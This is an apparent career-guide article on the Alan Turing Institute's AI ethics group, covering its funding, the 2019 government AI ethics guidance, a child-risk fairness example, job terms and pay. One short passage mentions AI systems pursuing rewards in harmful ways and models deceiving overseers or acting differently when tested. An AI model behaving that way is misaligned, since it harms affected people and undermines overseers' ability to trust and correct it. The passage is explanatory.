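# Ethics and responsible innovation research at the Alan Turing Institute as a career route

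## What is the ethics group at the Alan Turing Institute?

The ethics group at the Alan Turing Institute studies responsible innovation and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Responsible innovation means considering a technology's social effects while designing it, and changing the design accordingly. The group belongs to the institute's public policy programme, which works with government and regulators, and the institute's job adverts call it the "Ethics Theme". The group's director, David Leslie, wrote the UK government's 2019 guidance on AI ethics and safety. The group's future has been in doubt since 2025, when the institute promised more defence work under government pressure, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*.

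### The institute and its money

The Alan Turing Institute is a charity and the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) founded it in March 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds university research and is now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The institute began with data science and added AI to its title later, as its chair recalled in its strategy (Alan Turing Institute, 2023). Eight more universities, including Queen Mary University of London, joined in 2018. The institute rents about 2,300 square metres in the British Library's St Pancras building in central London.

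The government calls the Alan Turing Institute a "national institute", and people disagree about what that commits it to. A panel of outside experts who examined the institute in 2023 for EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) encountered several interpretations of the term and did not fully define it.

The institute has depended on public money from the start. The government put in £42 million for the first five years, and the founding universities added £5 million each. EPSRC now pays a core grant of £100 million over the five years to March 2029, rising from £18 million to £22 million a year, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). Most of a core grant pays for rent, executives, lawyers, IT, personnel staff and some programme management, so it supports only part of the research. The institute has to fund the rest through research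 grants, partners and contracts, which probably partly explains why its research posts tend to be fixed-term.

In the year to March 2025 the institute took in £49.0 million. Research councils supplied £22.7 million of that, and strategic and other research partners contributed £9.5 million. Another £14.4 million came through a trading subsidiary that handles the institute's defence and security partnership. The institute spent £58.1 million, a little over half of it on staff, and covered the gap from its reserves.

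The mix of government funding has changed more than the amount. According to the Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the institute, government grants and contracts together made up roughly 70 to 75 per cent of income in each of the four years to March 2025. Grants fell from £35.0 million in 2021-22 to £24.2 million in 2024-25, while contracts rose from £2.7 million to £12.9 million. This matters a good deal for someone who wants to do ethics research, because a grant usually leaves researchers some say over what they study, whereas a contract usually buys work on the customer's question.

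### The public policy programme

The institute launched the public policy programme in May 2018 to help governments use data-intensive technologies well. The reasoning was that ministers had become keen on AI faster than their departments had become competent at it. Cosmina Dorobantu, in *Rethink government with data science and AI*, a talk she gave as the programme's deputy director with figures from autumn 2019, counted 15 government announcements that mentioned data science or AI in 2015 and 271 in 2018. She then looked for the people who would have to deliver on them. LinkedIn turned up about 160 data scientists across 13 departments. The best-staffed department had 37, and one department had a single data scientist. (LinkedIn is a crude instrument, since it misses anyone without a profile, but the order of magnitude is telling.)

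Dorobantu argued that hiring alone would not fix this. She said departments could not match private salaries, struggled to judge the work of the contractors they paid instead, and had become cautious after past IT disasters. She concluded that independent academics had a duty to help.

Professor Helen Margetts directed the programme. Its staff met hundreds of policymakers before they settled on four original aims: to inform policy with data science, improve public services, help shape the rules for AI, and build ethical foundations for government's use of it.

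The programme acted as a go-between for public bodies and university researchers. By late 2019 it had hired a team of seven, and 70 public bodies had asked it for help, including 13 government departments, nine local authorities and eight police forces. The team oversaw more than 25 projects involving more than 65 academics from ten universities. At that stage, far more people did research for the programme from university posts than were employed by it.

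Officials often came to the programme with technical questions that also raised ethical ones. Dorobantu gave an example to Sam Trendall of *Civil Service World* (2019). After years of budget cuts, local authorities lacked the social workers to identify children at risk, and they were looking to machine learning to do it. She said a programmer could build such a system, though its accuracy was open to debate. The more important question was "whether you should write that algorithm in the first place", and it was usually left to the council's IT administrator. The programme took on that problem as a research project. Its work with regulators was closer to joint authorship. It helped run citizens' juries for the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. In these juries, members of the public discussed what sort of explanation they would want when an AI system informs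 a decision about them.

The programme was in demand, but little obliged government to keep using it. Five years after the programme began, the EPSRC panel found that nobody had defined how the institute should advise government or do research on its behalf. The panel saw good examples of policy work, but heard conflicting views on whether any single body could be the authoritative adviser on AI. It thought the role would need faster-moving staff, a higher-level mandate and significant money beyond what EPSRC could give.

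The Alan Turing Institute states on its AI ethics training website that "all research" in the programme was funded entirely with public money. For other work, the institute has taken money from companies such as Accenture and Roche. A researcher who distrusts AI ethics work funded by technology companies will find the programme's public funding attractive. The drawback is that, without private income, the research depends on what the government of the day wants from its research budget.

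### David Leslie and the tie to Queen Mary

Leslie came to the institute from American universities. He held posts in social studies at Harvard and in ethics, politics and economics at Yale, and then taught at Princeton's University Center for Human Values, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie*. In 2017-18 he took part in a Princeton research collaboration on ethical dilemmas in AI governance. That year he also held a fellowship at Boston University, where he worked on accountability and public participation in the governance of machine learning, according to CogX's conference biography, *David Leslie*.

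He started at the institute as the only Ethics Fellow in the public policy programme. He also chaired the institute's Data Ethics Group, which is separate from the ethics group. Malvika Sharan (2021), introducing the institute to an outside audience, listed him as "Ethics theme Lead". By January 2023, about four years after he started, his post had grown into a small department. When applications closed that month for the Alan Turing Institute's *Research Associate in Data Justice and Global Ethical Futures, Public Policy*, his title was Director of Ethics and Responsible Innovation Research, and the new recruit would work with several Ethics Fellows.

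Leslie is also Professor of Ethics, Technology and Society at Queen Mary University of London, a post he took up alongside his directorship. It is in the university's Digital Environment Research Institute (DERI), which made him one of four strategic appointments and described the job as research-intensive. The university wanted the joint role to connect DERI's researchers with the Turing's public policy programme, according to *The Digital Environment Research Institute Welcomes Professor David Leslie*. DERI was already the university's point of contact with the Turing.

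The group's staff therefore had a director who also worked at a university, and some had an affiliation there themselves. Smera Jayadeva, a researcher in the group, was also a visiting researcher at DERI. A visiting post is normally unpaid and held alongside a job. It gives a researcher academic colleagues outside the institute and a university's name on publications, which are useful to anyone who may later apply for a lectureship, but it does not provide job security. Leslie has a professorship to go to if the institute drops ethics research, whereas a visiting researcher whose contract at the institute ends has no salary from Queen Mary.

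### Ranks and size

Queen Mary University of London also passed on the group's vacancies to its own academics. One such notice, *Opportunities at The Alan Turing Institute*, from 2020 or later, lists as its most junior post a research assistant in digital ethics, for someone with a master's degree. The assistant reported to the Ethics Theme Lead, as Leslie's post was then called, and supported the Ethics Fellows' research.

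Research associates came next. They were postdoctoral researchers, or people with equivalent experience, and each worked mainly on one project. One associate post in the notice concerned the criminal justice system and was open to either a social scientist, who would study the ethics of data-driven policing and courts, or a technical researcher, who would work on fairness and explainability in the models. The duties listed in the 2023 advert also included building relationships with policymakers and representing the institute at events.

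An Ethics Fellow (called "Ethics Research Fellow" in the notice) reported to the Theme Lead and had a wider brief that covered advising public bodies on AI systems, doing original academic research, and involving the public in debates about regulation. This was a salaried job, distinct from the title of Turing Fellow, which more than 400 people held in September 2019, when the institute had about 70 researchers based on its premises.

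The group had at least one Senior Ethics Fellow above the Ethics Fellows, and a director above them. All three titles appear in UK Parliament's *The Alan Turing Institute*, a record of people from the institute who have given evidence to Parliament, so the director was not the only one who spoke to politicians. Titles did not always fit this ranking. Jayadeva's, for instance, was simply "Researcher".

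The group's total size is harder to establish. The seven staff of 2019 covered the whole programme, and their backgrounds ranged from economics and law to philosophy and ethics. In the winter of 2022-23 the institute was hiring several full-time postdoctoral researchers for four ethics projects at once, which suggests a group of about ten or more, though that is a guess. The institute listed four people on its AI ethics training programme in 2023 or later: Leslie, the Ethics Fellow Ann Borda, the research associate Antonella Perini, and Jayadeva. Someone joining a project would probably join a team of about that size, led by a professor who divides their time between two institutions.

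### Neighbouring teams and the research ethics panel

A search for AI governance jobs at the institute is likely to turn up a different team, AI Governance and Regulatory Innovation. This team is also in the public policy programme, but it has its own head and hires Policy Fellows, while the ethics group hires Ethics Fellows. Its main project is the AI Standards Hub, a collaboration with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory on technical standards as a way of governing AI. The post of *Policy Fellow, AI Governance (Standards and Regulation)*, advertised in June 2024, involved finding gaps in existing standards and regulations, possibly for shipping, farming or construction, and recommending how to fill them.

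The two teams' interests overlap. Both want people who know the AI ethics literature as well as the regulation, and the AI Standards Hub's people include Leslie and the governance team's staff. But their daily work differs: an ethics researcher might spend a month on what a council should ask before it buys a predictive system, while a colleague in governance would more likely spend it on whether an international standard covers that system. The programme had another team, AI for Public Services, which studied how machine learning was changing government itself.

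The institute's research ethics panel is separate from the ethics group. It reviews the institute's own projects before they start, like a university ethics committee. Under the Alan Turing Institute's *Turing Research Ethics (TREx) Policy*, researchers fill in a form, and a secretariat in the general counsel's office sorts the submissions by how much concern they are likely to raise. At least one reviewer reads each adequate submission before it goes to a panel of three to nine members. The most serious cases go to the chief executive. Panel members and reviewers usually serve for three years, and most of them have other jobs at the institute, some in support departments. The policy explicitly excludes other work on ethics. A member of the ethics group could volunteer as a reviewer, and would have to fill in the same forms as everyone else for their own projects.

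## What did its researchers produce, and who used it?

The ethics group is best known for its free 2019 guidance for public employees who build or buy AI systems. The government published it that June as part of a larger guide to using AI in the public sector. The government's Office for Artificial Intelligence and Government Digital Service led the larger guide, and the Turing's public policy programme contributed the material on ethics and safety, according to the University of Southampton's *Using AI in the public sector* (2019).

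### The 2019 guidance

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) starts with six kinds of harm that AI systems can cause. A system can discriminate, often because it learned from biased records or from data that leave some groups out. It can leave people with nobody to hold responsible for a decision about them, or produce results that nobody can explain. It can invade privacy and reduce human contact. It can also work badly, which hurts people and wastes public money. Leslie returns most often to responsibility. The public can demand reasons from an official but not from a statistical model, so he wants a person to be answerable at every stage of a project.

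The most general part of the guide is a set of four values for judging whether a project should go ahead: respect people's dignity, connect with each other sincerely, care for everyone's wellbeing, and protect justice and the public interest. Leslie drew them from medical ethics and human rights, and calls them the SUM values because they "support, underwrite, and motivate" responsible work. He does not rank them, so when two conflict, the team has to talk it through, which is little help if its members disagree.

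Four more practical principles, with the acronym FAST, apply to the work itself.

| Principle | Its parts | What the team writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Sound and representative data; a justifiable model design; outcomes that do not discriminate; users trained to apply the system without bias | A factsheet on the dataset; a public statement of the definition of fairness chosen |
| Accountability | Answerability (people justify decisions in plain language); auditability (others can check every step) | Records of the data, modelling, testing and use |
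| Sustainability | Effects on individuals and society; technical safety | A stakeholder impact assessment, revisited as the project advances; a running safety self-assessment |
| Transparency | Justifying the process; explaining an outcome; justifying that outcome | A process log that brings the records together |

A system should be fair and sustainable, while accountability and transparency let other people check that it is. The guide is advice, but data protection law requires fairness, accountability and transparency where a system handles personal data.

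The Process-Based Governance Framework turns all this into a plan. For each ethical task, the team sets out who does it, at which stage of the project, when they must follow it up and how they record it. A principle like fairness is easy to neglect unless a named person has to act on it by a set date. The team keeps the records in one digital log, so that it can show an auditor more than it shows the public.

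### What the guidance means by safety

Leslie uses "safety" in an engineer's sense and breaks it into four goals. Accuracy is the share of cases the system gets right, though a team may count some errors as worse than others. Reliability means the system behaves as its designers intended. Security means it resists tampering, keeps running and protects private information, even under attack. Robustness means it keeps working in harsh conditions, such as hostile inputs or user errors.

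Most of the dangers he describes arise in systems that learn from a fixed set of past examples, which can fail when the world changes or an attacker corrupts the training data. He comes closest to current worries about advanced models in a short passage on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Such a system may pursue the reward in a way that harms people and that its designers did not foresee. He recommends simulation before release, constant monitoring, more interpretable systems, and a built-in way for humans to override the system or shut it down.

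Researchers who study the most advanced models work on these remedies too, but they also ask whether a model can deceive its overseers, whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, and whether it could help someone build a weapon. These questions hardly arise for a system that scores benefit claims, and someone who wants to work on them would learn little from the 2019 guidance.

### A worked example: flagging children at risk

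Suppose a council wants a model that reads its records and flags children who may be at risk, so that social workers can reach them sooner. Under the framework, the team carries out a stakeholder impact assessment before building anything. The team lists the people the model would affect, identifies the most vulnerable, and goes through the four values, asking questions such as whether a parent could find out about a flag and challenge it, and whether a score would replace a conversation with the family. Because the stakes are high, the council should open this first assessment to the public. The team can still drop the project at this point, and dropping it later would waste more money.

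Next the team has to decide what the model should predict. This is hard because the council has no direct record of risk, only records of what social workers did, such as opening an investigation or taking a child into care. A model trained on those records predicts the council's behaviour, which may differ from what is happening to the child. Families who have had more contact with public services also have more records, and may look riskier for that reason alone.

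The team then writes the dataset factsheet, which covers where the records came from, how old they are and who is missing from them. While building the model, it looks for hidden stand-ins, such as postcode for ethnicity. If the model is too complex for anyone to check this, Leslie advises choosing a more transparent one.

The team also has to choose a definition of fairness, and an example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult. The model flags 80 per cent of the children who are really at risk and 5 per cent of the rest, in both of two groups. In the first group of 10,000 children, 200 are at risk, so the model flags 160 correctly and 490 wrongly, and misses 40. In the second group of 10,000, 400 are at risk, so it flags 320 correctly and 480 wrongly.

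Two of the guide's definitions of fairness compare error rates, and the model meets both. A third compares how often a flag is right, and the model fails it because a flag is right about 25 per cent of the time in the first group and 40 per cent in the second. As long as the groups' rates of risk differ, a useful model can meet all three definitions only if it never flags a child wrongly. Leslie acknowledges that such conflicts are unavoidable and lets the team choose which definition to use, but the team has to explain its choice publicly in plain language.

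Before launch, the team updates and publishes the impact assessment and sets dates for a public consultation and a review. It also trains the social workers, because some people defer to a computer and others ignore it. Social workers must also be able to explain to a parent in plain words why the model flagged a child. After launch, the team compares the system's results with what happens to families. If the council changes its threshold for opening an investigation, a model trained on the old records may become inaccurate even if no one has changed it. The governance framework should list a responsible person, a stage, a deadline and a record for each of these tasks.

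The weakness is that the team assesses its own work. Consultation and good records make it easier for outsiders to criticise the project, but guidance cannot give them the power to stop it.

### The 2020 review of children's social care

Leslie soon worked on a real case of this problem. What Works for Children's Social Care, an organisation that collects evidence for the sector, commissioned an ethics review from the Turing and the University of Oxford's Rees Centre, and the Department for Education paid for it. In *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care*, Leslie, Holmes and colleagues (2020) combined the four values of 2019 with the ethics of social work. They reviewed the literature, held a roundtable with 31 people from government, councils, research, charities and companies, and ran a workshop with ten family members who had experience of the care system.

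The reviewers first asked whether councils should use machine learning here at all, and examined three reasons for doubt. The first was financial, as investigations into possible serious harm had risen by 151 per cent in the decade to 2016-17 while budgets shrank, and people at the roundtable wondered whether councils wanted models mainly to save money. The second was that councils, their staff and families might not be ready for such tools. The third was inequality, since a model that learns from past decisions may repeat past discrimination. The reviewers also warned that a trend across a population does not justify a decision about one child. False alarms stigmatise families and intrude on their private lives, and missed cases leave children unprotected.

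The review advised a "cautious, thoughtful and inclusive approach", in the Alan Turing Institute's summary, rather than giving a yes or no. Its eight recommendations included a national requirement for responsible design, and consent-based ways of designing and buying models. It also recommended using data to study why families need social care, which is probably a safer use of the same records than scoring individuals.

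What Works then worked with four local authorities to test models that predicted eight outcomes for individual cases, mostly whether a case would escalate later, according to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children’s services* (2021). The study found no evidence that the models worked well. Michael Sanders, the organisation's director and a co-author of the study, said that anyone who believed in predictive analytics now had to publish how effective their models were, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. For a council deciding what to buy, this lack of evidence is probably a stronger argument than the ethics review. But a more accurate model would not have resolved the questions about consent, money and inequality.

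### Other projects

The group's other work gives an idea of what a recruit might do. Leslie co-wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), which the institute published jointly with the Information Commissioner's Office and which grew out of the same collaboration as the citizens' juries on AI explanations. The guidance distinguishes six things people may want explained: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, and what the organisation did about fairness, safety and the wider impact. Someone refused a loan may care most about the reasons, while a patient may care more about safety.

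The largest project was probably the update of the 2019 guidance. The government's 2021 National AI Strategy called for it as a "key action", and the Office for AI and EPSRC funded the work from 2021 to 2023, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024). The institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) describes the eight workbooks the group produced and the digital platform it planned to go with them. After an introduction, the workbooks cover sustainability (in two parts), fairness, data stewardship, safety, transparency and accountability. They include case studies and exercises so that civil servants can run workshops for colleagues. Antonella Perini, a research associate, led the work with outside partners to pilot the programme in public bodies, according to the institute. So even a fairly junior post can involve a lot of training and negotiation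 alongside the research.

HUDERIA took the group's approach abroad. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted the method in late 2024. It has four steps:

1. Assessors study the system and its setting, to see which rights it might threaten and whether it is a suitable solution at all.
2. They identify the people it would affect and decide how to involve them.
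3. They judge each possible harm by how grave it would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could undo it, and how likely it is.
4. They plan how to prevent or repair the harms, and repeat the assessment as the system changes.

This method is recognisably the 2019 stakeholder impact assessment, with human rights law in place of the four values. It is voluntary, and even countries that join the Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI may assess risks in some other way.

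The group also works with children. In May 2023 the Alan Turing Institute published research on what children know about AI, which found that they were excited by it but many did not feel safe online. In February 2025, ahead of that month's summit of world leaders in Paris, about 150 children met for a Children's AI Summit and produced a manifesto calling for better education about AI. The institute also ran a workshop on responsible innovation in Greater Manchester in 2019, and Christopher Burr helped the London borough of Camden with a data charter that residents had shaped.

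### Official adoption

The government officially adopted the 2019 guidance, publishing it as its own and asking for an update two years later. Defra, the environment department, also lists it with other AI guidance on an undated page, *Useful Links*. Other cases of adoption are less certain. In April 2024 the government published *Ethics triage self-assessment tool to identify risks*, a checklist for councils that develop data tools in children's social care. It has 25 assessments to complete before development begins, much like the first stage of Leslie's framework, but the similarity does not prove that the checklist drew on his work.

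The UK government now directs its staff mainly to newer documents. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards* recommends the government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, and its *Data and AI Ethics Framework* to civil servants. The framework, updated on 18 December 2025, covers much of the same ground as the 2019 guidance. It has seven principles, including privacy and environmental sustainability, and a self-assessment tool. Its introduction names three companion documents, which do not include the 2019 guidance.

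The framework still contains some of the group's ideas. It separates transparency about process from transparency about outcomes, as Leslie did, and recommends "process-centred governance frameworks". It also refers readers to the Information Commissioner's guidance on explaining AI decisions, without mentioning the Turing's part in it.

It is unclear whether the government has formally withdrawn the 2019 guidance. The Playbook formally replaced a different document, the *Generative AI Framework for HMG*. A civil servant looking for help today will probably find the newer documents first. The government also now does in-house some of the work it once did with the Turing. The Government Digital Service has its own Responsible Data and AI Team, which planned an interactive version of the ethics framework for April 2026.

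### Evidence of use

It is much harder to establish whether project teams followed the guidance. Two recent studies of responsible AI address closely related questions, but neither measured use of the 2019 guidance.

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), Kallina, Bohné and Singh compared official advice with commercial practice. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the Turing, then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten. The documents recommended consulting people outside the company, partly to give them some power over the system. Practitioners mostly consulted people to make a better product. About 28 per cent said their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent involved the public in its development. Most of the sample came from a paid survey site, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The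 gap still matters for councils because they often buy systems from companies and cannot easily consult the public about the purpose of a product that is already designed.

In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) studied UK local government. Between June and August 2025 they interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities, focusing on services for children with special educational needs. Participants described staff pasting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT without permission. They also complained of dependence on a few large suppliers, too little training, no agreed way to measure benefits or harms, and confusion about who was responsible for decisions. In one near miss, a social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary misrepresented the case. If she had not read it, the person might have received the wrong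 care plan.

Seventeen interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and Lyu and colleagues do not cite the 2019 guidance. They do cite earlier research which found that most local authorities relied on ordinary project management rather than a dedicated ethical framework, which is indirect evidence that few councils were following anything like Leslie's process. One participant said their council's AI policy was long, full of jargon and "buried somewhere". Another said only councils with enough capacity could manage best practice. Following the 2019 guidance involves several assessments, public consultations and a continuous log, so the councils that most need it are probably the least able to follow it.

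## Which posts did the group offer, and on what terms?

From 2020, the ethics group offered contracts of two or two and a half years in the adverts that gave a length. For posts above assistant level, it generally wanted a doctorate or equivalent experience.

The group's earliest known offer was better. In May 2018, the month the public policy programme began, the institute advertised a permanent Ethics Fellow post at £45,000 a year. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who then chaired the institute's Data Ethics Group, circulated the vacancy in *3 postdoctoral positions in ethics and digital technologies* (Floridi, 2018), alongside two postdoctoral jobs at Oxford that paid £31,076 to £38,833. The institute probably hired Leslie, who started out as the programme's only Ethics Fellow.

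All the posts below have closed. The last one was in the neighbouring AI governance team.

| Post | Closing date | Contract | Salary | Required background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Fellow | 6 June 2018 | Permanent | £45,000, negotiable | |
| Research associate, PATH-AI (UK–Japan project) | 15 March 2020 | 2.5 years | | |
| Ethics Fellow (two posts) | 26 April 2020 | | | PhD or equivalent experience in a field suited to the ethics of AI |
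| Ethics Research Fellow | 19 July, probably 2020 | | | As above |
| Research associate, criminal justice | 19 July, probably 2020 | | | PhD or equivalent experience, in social science or a technical field |
| Research assistant, digital ethics | 19 July, probably 2020 | | | Relevant master's degree |
| Research associate, data justice | 8 January 2023 | 2 years | | Postdoctoral |
| Research assistant, data justice | 8 January 2023 | 2 years | | |
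| Policy Fellow, AI governance | Advertised June 2024 | 2 years | £55,184–£56,779 | PhD or equivalent experience in social science, law, computing or another relevant field |

Many of the salaries are missing because the universities and mailing lists that passed the adverts on left them out.

### The research associate post of January 2023

The research associate in data justice and global ethical futures is a good example of the group's work at its busiest. The Alan Turing Institute planned to match each recruit to one of four projects, depending on their academic training, and expected them to help with the others when necessary:

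- teaching material for Turing Commons, the institute's national training platform;
- a method for assessing an algorithm's effects on human rights, with a user's guide, which was almost certainly part of the work on HUDERIA;
- research and public engagement on data justice, meaning who gains and who loses when organisations collect and use data, from the viewpoints of different cultures;
- a global network in which campaigners, officials, developers and affected communities could discuss AI policy.

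The research had to lead to something an official could use, such as a framework, a policy proposal or a recommendation for regulation. Associates would also write work plans, look for academics elsewhere in the Turing's network who could contribute, and help the communications team get the research into the press.

The list of duties was largely standard text, so a candidate could learn more from the projects. Much of the list matches, nearly word for word, the Alan Turing Institute's *Social Science Research Fellow for Women in Data Science and AI* (2019), an advert for a different project in the same programme. The 2023 duties also mention partners in children's rights, although none of the four projects was about children. That phrase may be left over from the previous round of hiring, the Institute's *Research Associate, Data Justice and Global Ethical Futures*, which closed in December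 2021 and included a project on children's rights and AI among its three.

The duties include producing research outputs for a range of audiences, from policymakers and researchers to the general public, but do not specifically include publishing in academic journals. The Alan Turing Institute's *Research Associate, Participatory AI & Data Justice*, an October 2022 advert for interview-based research on data and modern slavery, explicitly required the associate to publish in peer-reviewed journals. That post was also for two years, but the advert did not place it in the ethics group. An associate in the ethics group who wanted a lectureship afterwards would have needed to set aside time for journal articles, because workshops and guides could easily fill the job.

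The group recruited research assistants for the same four projects, with the same closing date and two-year term. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Research Assistant in Data Justice and Global Ethical Futures, Public Policy*, the assistants would do desk research and fieldwork, organise workshops, and attend meetings with government, charities and the media. They reported to the Research Associate for Data Science and Ethics, so an associate could gain some experience of managing people.

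### What selectors asked for

The phrase "PhD or equivalent experience" recurs in the adverts for fellows and associates, but they do not explain what would count as equivalent. The Alan Turing Institute's *Ethics Fellows at the Turing*, from April 2020, did not require a particular discipline, only one that provides "suitable theoretical tools" for understanding the ethical issues AI raises and its effects on society. The notice that Queen Mary University of London passed to its academics said the vacancies might interest people in philosophy, law, politics, psychology, economics, computer science and mathematics, among other fields.

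The people hired had similarly varied backgrounds. Christopher Burr, an Ethics Fellow, is a philosopher of cognitive science, according to PhilPeople's *Christopher Burr*. Mhairi Aitken, who held the same title in 2023, is a sociologist, according to Advertising Week. Morgan Briggs, the Research Associate for Data Science and Ethics, trained as a data scientist, according to the Scottish AI Summit.

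The criminal justice post had stricter requirements on method. Applicants could have a doctorate in science and technology studies (the study of how science and society shape each other), digital ethics or public policy. They could instead have a doctorate in a natural, computer or social science, with experience of programming or advanced statistics. Few philosophers could have qualified, because Queen Mary University of London said both kinds of applicant should have experience of formal methods, such as statistical learning theory (the mathematics of how well a model trained on one set of data will do on another).

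PATH-AI needed a research associate who could work across cultures, because it compared what privacy, agency and trust mean in the UK and Japan. The Turing ran the project with the University of Edinburgh and the Japanese research institution RIKEN. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Research Associate in Intercultural AI Ethics*, the associate would bring religious, philosophical, psychological and legal studies into debates about AI ethics and lead an international effort to design rules for AI with the people affected. James Wright, a research associate on the project, had a doctorate in anthropology and science and technology studies and had written a book about care robots in Japan, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Are robots the solution to Japan's care crisis?*.

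A good policy report probably helped an application to the ethics group, but a doctorate was the safer qualification. The clearest evidence on policy writing comes from two posts in the same programme but outside the group. The Institute required its 2019 research fellow to have a publication record, which could include policy reports and white papers as well as journal articles. The fellow also had to be able to "communicate research and advocate policy" to different audiences. Experience of working in government, a think tank or a technology company was desirable but not required. The Institute described publications in much the same way for the 2024 Policy Fellow, and adjusted what it expected to the applicant's career stage. It also wanted an excellent understanding of both the technical and the management side of AI, and a strong interest in law and international standards.

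Applicants for the 2019 fellowship sent a CV, a cover letter, two writing samples, the names of two referees and a one-page proposal setting out their research questions and methods. Interviews took place 11 days after the closing date. Any offer depended on the right to work in the UK and a criminal records check.

The group advertised for two Ethics Fellows in April 2020 and probably for another that July. It may have been growing, or have failed to fill one of the April posts. The adverts do not show how many people applied, how many the institute interviewed, or whether it filled every post.

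### Pay

The 2018 figure of £45,000 is the only salary in the table for a post in the ethics group itself, but adverts from other teams allow an estimate of later pay. In March 2024 the Alan Turing Institute (2024) offered £53,576 to £55,125 for a digital ethics fellow in its defence programme. In June the Policy Fellow advert offered £55,184 to £56,779, which is 3 per cent more at both ends, to within a pound or so. The institute was evidently using one pay band for fellows in different programmes and had just raised it, so an Ethics Fellow was probably on the same band. UK prices had risen by roughly a quarter since 2018, so a fellow's pay had more or less kept up with inflation.

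Research associates and assistants earned less. In June 2024, the Alan Turing Institute (2024) offered £44,180 to £49,966 for a research associate to study how people and AI systems work together. Its finance programme offered a research assistant £40,148 on a 12-month contract that year. In 2017, before the ethics group existed, Floridi advertised a 12-month secondment at £35,000 in *Research Assistant in Data Ethics, Alan Turing Institute, London*. If the two assistant posts were of the same rank, pay at that rank rose more slowly than prices between 2017 and 2024.

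By 2024 the institute expected staff to work in its London office at least four days a month, though some jobs required more. A researcher could therefore live some distance from London, which matters on an assistant's salary.

### Project money and short contracts

A contract on PATH-AI could last until the grant-funded project ended. UKRI funded the project (University of Edinburgh Business School, 2020), which ran from January 2020 to December 2022 (Bangor University, *Advisory Board of PATH-AI*). The institute was still taking applications for the associate post in March 2020. Someone who started that July on a two-and-a-half-year contract would have finished in December 2022, when the project ended.

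A researcher on a two-year contract who takes three months to settle in and spends the last six applying for jobs has 15 months left for research, and a journal article can easily take a year to go from submission to publication. An associate who started in spring 2023 would have reached the end of the contract in spring 2025, when the group's future was coming into doubt. The institute had not promised an extension in the advert, though the associate could have applied for another post there.

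These terms offered little job security, but they were normal for British research. About 70 per cent of UK postdoctoral researchers are on fixed-term contracts, and half of those contracts last two years or less, according to *Going beyond compliance to build on the Researcher Development Concordat*, an article in *eLife*. Only about 30 per cent of researchers are still in academic research three years after finishing a doctorate.

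The Alan Turing Institute offered longer contracts to some technical researchers. In June 2019 it advertised separate fellowships in "Safe and Ethical AI" for people with a machine-learning background. They lasted three years, with a possible two-year extension, and paid £45,000 to £50,000. The social science fellow hired in the public policy programme that year had the same salary range but only a two-year contract.

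### Where people went next

Some of the group's researchers stayed at the institute for years. Aitken worked at Edinburgh and then at Newcastle, on a publicly funded project about machine learning in banking, before becoming an Ethics Fellow. By July 2025 she was a Senior Ethics Fellow and led the research on children and AI, according to QuantIC's *Mhairi Aitken* (2025). She was also a visiting senior lecturer at Queen Mary.

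Burr finished his doctorate in 2017 and worked at Bristol and Oxford before joining the Turing. He later left the public policy programme but stayed at the institute. He now describes himself as a senior researcher in its Tools, Practices and Systems programme, where he leads a hub for work on digital twins, which are computer models updated to match a real object or system. His interests still include data ethics and responsible innovation, so he could change programmes without giving up his subject.

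Wright was still at the Turing in May 2023, when he gave a talk at Oxford, according to OxTalks' *Dr James Wright*. That was five months after PATH-AI was due to end. Either the institute found more money for him or the project ran late. The Oxford Internet Institute still called PATH-AI his current project, which makes a late finish more likely.

SJ Bennett is the clearest known case of someone going from the group's work to a senior academic post, after at least one more postdoctoral job. The Alan Turing Institute lists Bennett among the past contributors to its AI ethics workbooks, as a postdoctoral researcher at Durham. Bennett's title in Durham University's *Dr Sam Bennett* is Associate Professor (Research) in the geography department. Bennett has kept working on AI, with articles in 2025 on government's use of generative AI and on ambiguity in AI ethics.

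Cami Rincon was a Research Application Officer at the Turing and led the update of the 2019 guidance, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London policy research organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI. Rincon left the Turing for the Ada Lovelace Institute and is now a senior researcher there, studying whether responsible AI practices are effective. So someone without a fellow's or associate's title could lead one of the group's main projects and then use that experience to get a research job elsewhere.

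Briggs also appears among the workbooks' past contributors, but with the old Turing job title and no new employer. These few careers are not a representative sample, and they probably make the group look better than a full list would, because people who leave research have less reason to keep a public profile.

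## Can an ethics researcher still be hired there?

An ethics researcher probably can't be hired into the institute's ethics group, and it is unclear whether the group still exists. The institute does still hire people to study the responsible use of AI in national security. Both co-directors of the public policy programme left in 2025. UKRI has since asked the institute to build a single mission around resilience, security and defence, and most of the jobs it listed in October 2026 were for scientists and engineers.

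### How the institute narrowed its work

The institute had started to narrow its research before ministers asked for more defence work. Its Turing 2.0 strategy, published in March 2023, concentrated on "grand challenges" in health, the environment, and defence and national security. The EPSRC panel reported in April 2024 that the institute's work had clear value but its governance was holding it back, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). In May 2024, EPSRC awarded the £100 million core grant, with conditions about focus.

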